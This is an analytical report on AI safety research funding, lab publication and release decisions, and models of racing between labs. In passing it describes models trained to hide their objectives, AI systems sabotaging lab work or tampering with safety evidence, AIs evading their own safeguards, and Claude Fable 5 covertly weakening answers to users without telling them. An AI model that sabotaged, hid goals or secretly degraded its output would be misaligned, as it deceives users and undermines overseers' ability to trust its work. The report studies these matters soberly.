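A lab can also decide what outsiders may examine. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write mostly about social media, where this has gone on longest. In one collaboration, Meta agreed to give four selected research groups data about teenagers on its platforms, but the groups may not ask which posts the teenagers saw. They can study how much teenagers use the platforms, but not whether particular posts harm them. Meta's own researchers had already found that content close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

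AI labs hold similar records of how people use their chatbots. They also control access to unreleased models and to their own safety systems. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. The assessors can study questions that no outsider could study before, but they work under agreed protocols on the scope of their work and the publication of their findings.

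The cost of compute limits which questions a researcher can study. Testing how a published model answers medical questions is cheap, but finding out when during training a frontier model learns to deceive its users could require training one, which is far more expensive.

Someone who controls one of these resources may have no power over the others. For example, a foundation that pays a researcher's salary cannot give that researcher a lab's user records.

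### Papers with company funding

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) compares 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using their acknowledgements to identify funders. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data.

| | Company funding | Public or nonprofit funding | No declared funding |
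|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2018–2022 | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Average age of the work they cite | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |

Gnewuch and Ruas's comparison of highly cited papers is misleading because the citation threshold differs between the groups. They report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a paper with public or nonprofit funding needed 893.

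Gnewuch and Ruas's other two findings are weaker than their paper's title suggests. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than other papers cited them, which they call insularity, but both of the other groups were more insular by the same measure. Company-funded papers also cited newer work, but it was only about three months newer than the work cited by papers without declared funding.

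A citation count measures how much later researchers used or discussed a paper, not whether the paper was right or whether its funding caused the attention. Companies may choose to fund people who are already well known, and they publish tools that others have to cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, which would explain less than 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% they state.

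More importantly, citations say little about which questions go unstudied. For that, someone has to count papers by subject.

### What the labs' safety papers are about

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about training models with human feedback and 19 were about interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. Another ten were about reliability in unusual situations, and nine tested models for dangerous abilities. None dealt specifically with risks from AI systems interacting with one another.

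Delaney and colleagues asked what a company stands to gain from each area of safety research. Such research can improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. For example, the training with human feedback that stops a chatbot from insulting people also makes it more helpful.

Delaney and colleagues named three subjects that companies had little reason to study: interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. They were at least partly wrong about model organisms, since Anthropic published a study in 2025 of a model it had trained to hide its objective. Their analysis left out the values of a lab's staff and leaders, which may explain the mistake.

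*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of safety that included harm from products already in use. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing, most of it before release. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities.

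Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for high-risk uses and harms. These are some of their counts, adjusted for how many of each paper's authors worked at each institution.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
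| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| False or invented answers | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

The companies published unusually little on misinformation and medicine, but the share of their papers on false answers was about twice the universities' share. One would expect this if commercial value influenced the choice of subject, because a chatbot that invents facts loses customers. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

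Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', while the high-risk subjects made up only 4% and 6%. These counts therefore don't show that companies neglect safety while universities attend to it. They leave out unpublished work and the reports that labs issue with new models, and a keyword search misses relevant papers that use different words.

Other evidence suggests the skew extends well beyond the labs. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated measurements, and only 11% mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva's definitions explain part of that gap, because they place harm to people and groups under ethics, and misalignment, misuse and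 loss of control under safety. Estimates of the field's size also depend heavily on who is counting. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that researchers overlook addiction and the loss of skills, puts safety at about 12% of papers at leading conferences in 2025, nearly twice Silva's figure for that year.

Most conference papers acknowledge no company funding, so there must be other reasons why so few study people. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them at universities. The main obstacles they reported to studying people were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers also tended to value such studies less. By contrast, a researcher can run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, on a new model in an afternoon.

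### When a skew is a mistake

Labs have good reasons to concentrate on alignment and testing before release. They can study a model that nobody else has seen and change how it is trained. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, waiting for evidence of harm after release would be disastrous. It might therefore make sense for labs to study models before release, and for universities and governments to study what happens afterwards.

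Labs may also deal with some harms without writing papers about them. A team that notices a chatbot encouraging self-harm can change the chatbot the same day, and that work will not appear in counts of research papers.

A skew in topics is a mistake if moving some money or staff to a neglected question would prevent more harm. We can't judge this by counting papers, because one paper on one subject may be worth fifty on another. But labs can leave the study of harm from deployed products to outside researchers only if those researchers can see how people use AI. Strauss and colleagues note that the labs hold those records and have commercial and legal reasons to keep them private. This makes the gap in research on deployed products more worrying than the labs' preference for alignment.

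### Who pays for safety research outside the labs

Independent safety research depends mainly on philanthropy. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organization has given away about $7 billion and expects to give $2 billion in 2026. Much of that money goes to global health and animal welfare. The figures below are rough mid-2026 estimates of what the main funders give to AI safety alone.

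| Funder | Source of money | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit's own funds | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $20–40 million |
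| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and his wife, Wendy | $10 million | $20 million |

Coefficient provided about three quarters of the 2025 total, though some grants may be counted twice because the funders also give through one another. Its share may fall below 60% in 2026, mostly because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are expanding.

Several funders often support the same organisation. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of frontier models, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If one of them pulled out, FAR.AI would still have the others.

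The OpenAI Foundation's safety programme, "AI resilience", covers model safety, biological and computer security, and AI's effects on young people. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, one of the few OpenAI co-founders still at the company, would lead it. Safety also competes for funding with the Foundation's other programmes. In October 2026 the Foundation gave $50 million to 163 community groups, arts organisations and news outlets, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

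Government programmes are smaller. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the body that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024 the British research agency ARIA began a £59 million programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, and in 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment. The fund's partners include Anthropic and Amazon, so AI companies are sometimes involved in public funding too. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep staff.

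### The Anthropic fortune

Anthropic's share sale could lead to donations far larger than all these sums. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, a portion worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). One percent of that is roughly what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026.

The founders have not said how much, if any, will go to safety research. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as revocable statements of intent with no legal force. The founders may have to wait up to a year after the share sale before they can sell or donate most of their stock.

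Anthropic put about 847 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. The shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Employees have also pledged about $23 billion of stock, which Anthropic will match with roughly $53 billion more, according to an estimate that Canelakes cites.

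The Fund may do little for independent safety research. Anthropic says it keeps its safety research inside the company because the work has commercial as well as public value. The Fund is meant for other things, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to groups of people whose jobs AI affects. It could still support outside safety research, but Anthropic owns the Fund outright, so Anthropic would be paying for studies of its own product's dangers.

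### What happened when FTX collapsed

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 showed AI safety researchers the risk of relying on one donor. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had launched the Future Fund that February, with AI safety among its main interests. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to various causes. FTX ran out of money in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

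FTX's bankruptcy also affected grantees who had already been paid. The Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, decided to return $1.25 million because it believed the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Other recipients had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would demand their grants back. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost funding, which helped them but left the field even more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

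FTX had also invested in Anthropic. The FTX estate sold a stake of roughly 8% in 2024, reportedly for $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had therefore funded both a frontier lab and some of the researchers most concerned about such labs.

The field has more donors now, but many of their fortunes would fall together in a crash. The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the market value of AI companies. The giving pledge by Anthropic's founders shows how quickly that value can change. The pledge was worth nearly $80 billion in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Less than a month later, it was worth $112 billion. A crash could shrink it just as fast, and labs short of money might cut their own safety work at the same time.

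### Donors who own shares in the labs

A donor with shares in Anthropic profits from research that makes Claude safe enough to sell more widely, and would lose money if a study persuaded governments to take Claude off the market. The donor might also gain from a study of a competitor's failures. Even if the donor never interferes, a researcher who hopes for another grant may choose to study a lab other than Anthropic, or a different question.

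Such ties are common in AI safety because the people who worried about AI early often also invested in it early. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz also invested in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Berger replies that nobody else was paying for this work. Smith asked him whether organisations such as Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, would exist without philanthropy, and he said they "clearly would not". Coefficient granted Redwood $36 million in November 2025. OpenAI called in Redwood in July 2026 to help analyse a breach of the software platform Hugging Face by AI agents. Berger also insisted that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

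He has an interest in saying so, but the record supports much of his reply. Coefficient began funding AI safety about a decade ago, when few governments or companies would. That justifies taking the money, but it is a weaker defence of how donors choose among questions, since a field can owe its existence to donors and still avoid the subjects that would most harm their interests.

Tallinn's giving shows that owning shares does not always have this effect. His stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, stricter liability laws and off-switches, several of which could reduce the value of his investments. But he is only one donor, and a very unusual one. Now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market, many more people will be deciding whether to fund research that could reduce the value of their shares.

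### What a lab's owner would be least likely to fund

The incentives that Delaney and colleagues describe suggest that an owner has least reason to fund research on a question when the answer cannot improve the product, could reduce sales or invite regulation, and would help competitors as much as the owner's own lab. Five questions meet at least one of these conditions.

| Question | Why an owner might avoid it | Who pays now |
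|---|---|---|
| Do chatbots make people dependent or less skilled? | The remedy may be to use them less | Mainly universities, with some lab grants |
| Can a lab's AI evade its own safeguards? | A bad result could delay a release | Labs, and philanthropy through groups such as Redwood |
| What happens when different companies' AI agents interact? | Competitors share the benefit | Macroscopic, among others |
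| Could a different kind of AI be provably safe? | It might make existing models obsolete | The British government, through ARIA |
| How could governments slow or stop AI development? | It would limit the owner's business | Tallinn |

Owners sometimes fund uncomfortable questions. OpenAI let outsiders examine its safeguards, and in November 2026 it pledged $2 million, in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, to measure AI's risks and benefits for children. The sum is small for a company whose chatbot a billion people use, but it funds research on a harm from AI use that the companies' own papers had mostly ignored.

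The question about dependence looks hardest for anyone outside the labs to study. Tallinn can pay people to design speed limits for AI without a lab's permission, and the British government can finance a new kind of AI. A philanthropist who wants to know whether ChatGPT makes heavy users lonelier can pay for surveys and experiments, but only OpenAI has the full records of what those users asked and how the chatbot replied. Strauss and colleagues propose that labs give approved researchers access to such records, with privacy protection for users and legal protection for those who share and study the data. Philanthropists could fund that research, but only if the labs agreed to open their records or a government made them.

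## Who decides what is published and released

Besides controlling its users' records, a lab decides whether outsiders may read how it built a model, download the model or pay to use it. Each kind of access lets outsiders check something different, though people often call all three "release".

### Four kinds of release

A lab can publish its methods, explaining how it trained a model or reached a result in enough detail for others to repeat the work. It can publish the weights, letting anyone download the trained model. It can sell access, keeping the model on machines that the lab or a cloud company runs while customers send it requests. It can also keep a model for its own staff.

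| Kind of release | What outsiders can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods | Whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the method works, if they can afford to repeat it | How the finished model behaves, unless the lab also gives access to it |
| Publishing weights | What the model can do, how it works inside, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards | The training data and methods |
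| Selling access | How the product answers the requests they send | Whether an answer comes from the model alone or from filters around it |
| Internal use only | What the lab reports or shows to evaluators it has let in | Almost everything else, sometimes including the model's existence |

A lab can choose one kind without the others. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, for example, but not their training data.

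Keeping a model inside the lab stops criminals from buying access to it, but does not protect anyone from the model's own misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework, treats sabotage by an AI system as most likely to arise first inside AI companies. A model that does much of a lab's work could influence the training of its successors or tamper with evidence about their safety.

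### Who has the final say

Safety frameworks usually set out who can approve a risky model, though some are much more specific than others. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from frameworks they published in 2025.

| Lab | Who makes the final decision | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he designates | A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
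| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one situation |
| Google DeepMind | Company councils, such as its AGI Safety Council | Safety and responsibility teams |
| Meta | An unnamed "leadership team" | Research and product teams, and other reviewers as needed |
| xAI | Not specified | "Risk owners" for dangers such as hacking |

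OpenAI's advisory group consists of the company's own leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, top management can reject its recommendations.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of staff who oversees the framework. The officer and the chief executive decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve the risk assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other labs' models are already dangerous. But the officer also interprets the framework, and so would presumably judge whether a case relies on that argument heavily enough to need their approval.

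This procedure comes from a voluntary policy that the board can change after consulting the trust. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that the board make such decisions.

Meta and xAI are vague about who approves a model, but this matters less than it might elsewhere because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have the votes to replace the directors and, through them, the managers.

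### How openness shrank

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a paper but released only a small version of the model, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI called this a staged release.

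When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it promised to discuss that decision publicly in six months, but it gave no date for publishing the missing details about GPT-4.

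In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and nearly every other chatbot, and its competitors built successful products on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had required more approvals before researchers could publish, and had held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former and current staff told the newspaper that the lab was reluctant to publish work that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. That reluctance could hide safety problems as well as trade secrets.

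Meta kept releasing open models the longest. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that Meta could afford to share them because it did not make money by selling access. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs came out in 2026 without open weights. Zuckerberg had cited safety, but by then Meta was also spending far more on researchers and data centres, which made giving away the results more expensive.

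### Unreleased models and chosen customers

The labs now have models stronger than those they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people said the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing general release does not by itself stop a lab from using those models. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

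What the public learns about unreleased models depends mainly on rules the labs write for themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and only some of the risks from internal use. OpenAI publishes its safety findings when it launches a model, so it may never publish a report on a model it doesn't launch.

Anthropic goes further in its policy, promising to report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including the riskiest internal ones. If it concludes that an internal model poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly assessed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) identifies one of the company's models only as "Model 2".

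Evaluators who work inside a lab can see more than any report contains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require labs to admit such evaluators and give them access like that of employees. Anthropic has begun working with some.

A lab can limit access to chosen customers instead of keeping a model internal or selling it generally. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would release its Astra model widely but at first reserve the model's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic did something similar with an earlier Mythos model in April, and the government has since ordered or requested such limits.

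Selective access gives defenders a head start, but it also gives the chosen companies an advantage over everyone else. The partners Anthropic named in April included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, all of which supply Anthropic with compute or money. They were sensible choices, since much of the world runs on their software and hardware. But an outsider can't tell whether a smaller company with equally important software was left out because it had nothing to offer Anthropic.

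The most capable open-weight models now come mainly from China. American labs still release some. OpenAI released two in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2, but kept its best model closed. Chinese labs also keep some models private, including Alibaba's large Qwen3-Max. They have commercial reasons to release others, because foreign developers who would not send their data to a Chinese company may still download its model.

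These releases limit what an American lab can achieve by withholding a model. If open models reach the same hacking ability six or seven months later, as GLM-5.3 did, defenders gain about that much time.

### The withheld cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

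The safety reason for secrecy is strong, because a published method could help criminals and hostile states read private data until organisations replace the vulnerable algorithms. Correcting a programming error would not be enough, since the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing the algorithms in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer.

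The labs also have commercial reasons to withhold their methods, which could show competitors how to get similar results from their own models. An announcement without methods still advertises what the unreleased models can do, and customers can't test the claim. The government may have its own reasons, since intelligence agencies can exploit a weakness that others don't know about.

Anthropic's earlier behaviour supports the safety explanation. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. If Anthropic mainly wanted to hide its methods from competitors, it had a similar reason to withhold these attacks. However, it had found them with a model it had already announced, so it had less to hide.

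Safety is a weaker explanation for withholding the dates, because knowing when a lab found a weakness does little to help an attacker exploit it. But the dates would show how quickly unreleased models are improving, and how long the labs and the government waited before warning the public. Secrecy also did harm by leaving people to guess how bad the problem was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the labs and the administration coordinated their statements.

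The best evidence of the labs' motives will come once most organisations have replaced the vulnerable algorithms. The safety reason for withholding the methods will then be weaker, so if the labs still refuse to publish them, the reason is probably commercial or political.

Outside cryptographers could check some claims sooner. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A lab could also show that the attack works without releasing the code, by recovering a key that an outsider had chosen, though this would reveal which algorithm was weak. An attack that only makes codebreaking somewhat faster is harder to check and may need experts to examine a proof.

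Anthropic already has a review procedure for risk reports that could help with withheld research findings. When it removes important information from a risk report on a model that can largely automate AI research, it must show a nearly complete version to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer publishes an opinion on whether the omissions were justified. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a similar review for withheld research findings or specifies who decides to withhold them.

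### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage that caused a dispute. When users asked for help developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or training systems, Anthropic would use safeguards to make the answers worse without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. By contrast, users who made risky requests about hacking or biology could see that a weaker model had taken over.

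AI researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic apologised the next day. It kept the limits but made them visible by sending such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and telling the user each time, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic "reversed course", but it ended only the concealment. His main objection, that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make, applies equally to the visible limits.

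The concealment made the model harder to evaluate. An outsider who tested how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have measured a deliberately weakened version and concluded that the model was less capable than it was. The system card disclosed that the model could be weakened in this way, but a tester could not tell which answers were affected.

Anthropic's safety reason for the limits was that recent models can speed up the development of their successors, and it did not want to help the developers most willing to break its rules. It said it hid the limits because users can probe visible safeguards for gaps, so visible ones take longer to build, whereas hidden ones let it launch quickly and block fewer harmless requests. A quick launch also had commercial value. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had confidentially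 filed for its share sale just over a week earlier.

The limits could also protect Anthropic's business, because its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research. In his view, the policy would let the frontier advance while widening Anthropic's lead. Anthropic could answer that it is more careful than its competitors, but outsiders would have to take its word for that.

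One way to tell the motives apart is to see whether Anthropic accepts similar limits on itself. In November it announced that it would try waiting 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. The wait slows Anthropic's own research, which is some evidence of a safety motive. But it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed for the whole industry, and Anthropic announced it more than five months after limiting its customers.

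Exemptions are another test of the motive. Anthropic already lets some trusted users past its safeguards on biology and chemistry. If danger is the main concern, it could also exempt university researchers who study how training makes models deceptive, after checking who they are and how they protect their work. If it turned them away but exempted large customers whose work was just as risky, the commercial explanation would be much more convincing.

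## Why competing labs may spend too little on safety

Anthropic's short wait could be sincere even though Dario Amodei wants a longer one for the whole industry. A lab that waits alone bears all the losses from the delay but removes only part of the danger, because its competitors keep going.

The race argument extends this reasoning to all spending on safety. It has three premises.

1. Arriving first pays. The first lab to build a much more capable model expects to win customers, money or power that later labs cannot easily take back.
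2. Caution costs time. A lab that moves compute and staff to safety research has less of both for building its next model.
3. Harm is shared. A disaster caused by one lab also hurts its competitors and everyone else.

If all three premises are true, each lab has a reason to cut safety, even if they would all prefer to slow down together. The premises don't show how much safety the labs would give up, so economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of the race.

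### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this kind. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

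A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger the parameter µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk taking.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so the higher chance of winning gains it about 0.008. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the team loses about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so either team is better off making the cut.

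The gain from cutting safety shrinks as safety falls. When both teams reach 0.5, the gain and the loss are both 0.005, and neither team can do better by changing only its own safety level, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is then 50%, and each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would get if both chose complete safety.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

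The teams are less safe when they know more. If both know both capabilities, the stronger team can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and a safety level of 0.4, for example, it would lose to a weaker team that chose a level just under 0.1. The weaker team would choose that level because it would prefer a small chance of success to its competitor's victory. Two randomly chosen capabilities differ by a third on average, so the average risk of disaster is 67%.

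The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With enmity e = 0.5 and the importance of capability µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2% to 0.5%.

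Enmity can reflect a lab's commercial interests rather than dislike of its competitors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies, which may prefer a competitor's success to a disaster because coming first brings only a modest advantage, or because a disaster would damage the economy they depend on. Enmity would therefore be low in a market where several labs can prosper.

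### Compute, safety knowledge and danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, and safety research has no time to catch up. Gan's model adds time by following three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab's compute doubles every six months, whatever the lab does. A lab going at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

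Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period. It rises in proportion to the square root of the compute used for research, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Research also becomes more productive as models improve, and is ten times as productive by the end. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, and F rises from 0.5 to 1 in about the last three.

In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. A year of research at the 5% share of compute cuts the danger at each later capability level to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. Giving safety four times the compute makes this learning only 1.5 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of it needs no dedicated compute and that extra compute has diminishing returns for the other half.

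The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe strikes, per month, if it has not struck already:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. h(F) is the danger of using a model of a given capability, and k(F) is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Slower research means more months of exposure at each capability level, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow, and in Gan's baseline the extra knowledge matters more.

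The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

### How long a research cut delays arrival

If a lab uses a constant x percent of its compute for capability research, it finishes the takeoff period after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If the lab cuts research from 50% to 25%, T is 22.1 months. The square root of 50/25 is 1.414, and 2^(18/12) − 1 is 1.828. Their product is 2.586, and adding 1 gives 3.586. This equals 2 to the power of 1.842, and 12 × 1.842 is 22.1.

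Halving research delays arrival by only 4.1 months, because the slower lab reaches each later stage with more compute than it would have had at full speed. Without that growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months, according to a companion paper by Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

### The contest and the hazard externality

In Gan's main model, half of the labs' total value is a commercial prize that goes to one lab, and the other half is business split equally among them. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating any one competitor to the prize by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched competitors would win 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all of them.

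A lab will accept another month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by enough to be worth the wait. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to make up for receiving the money later. A racing lab requires about 0.083, which has three parts:

- 0.0025 for receiving the money later
- 0.005 for the hazard externality, because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it adds
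- 0.075 for the contest, because waiting lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
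| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

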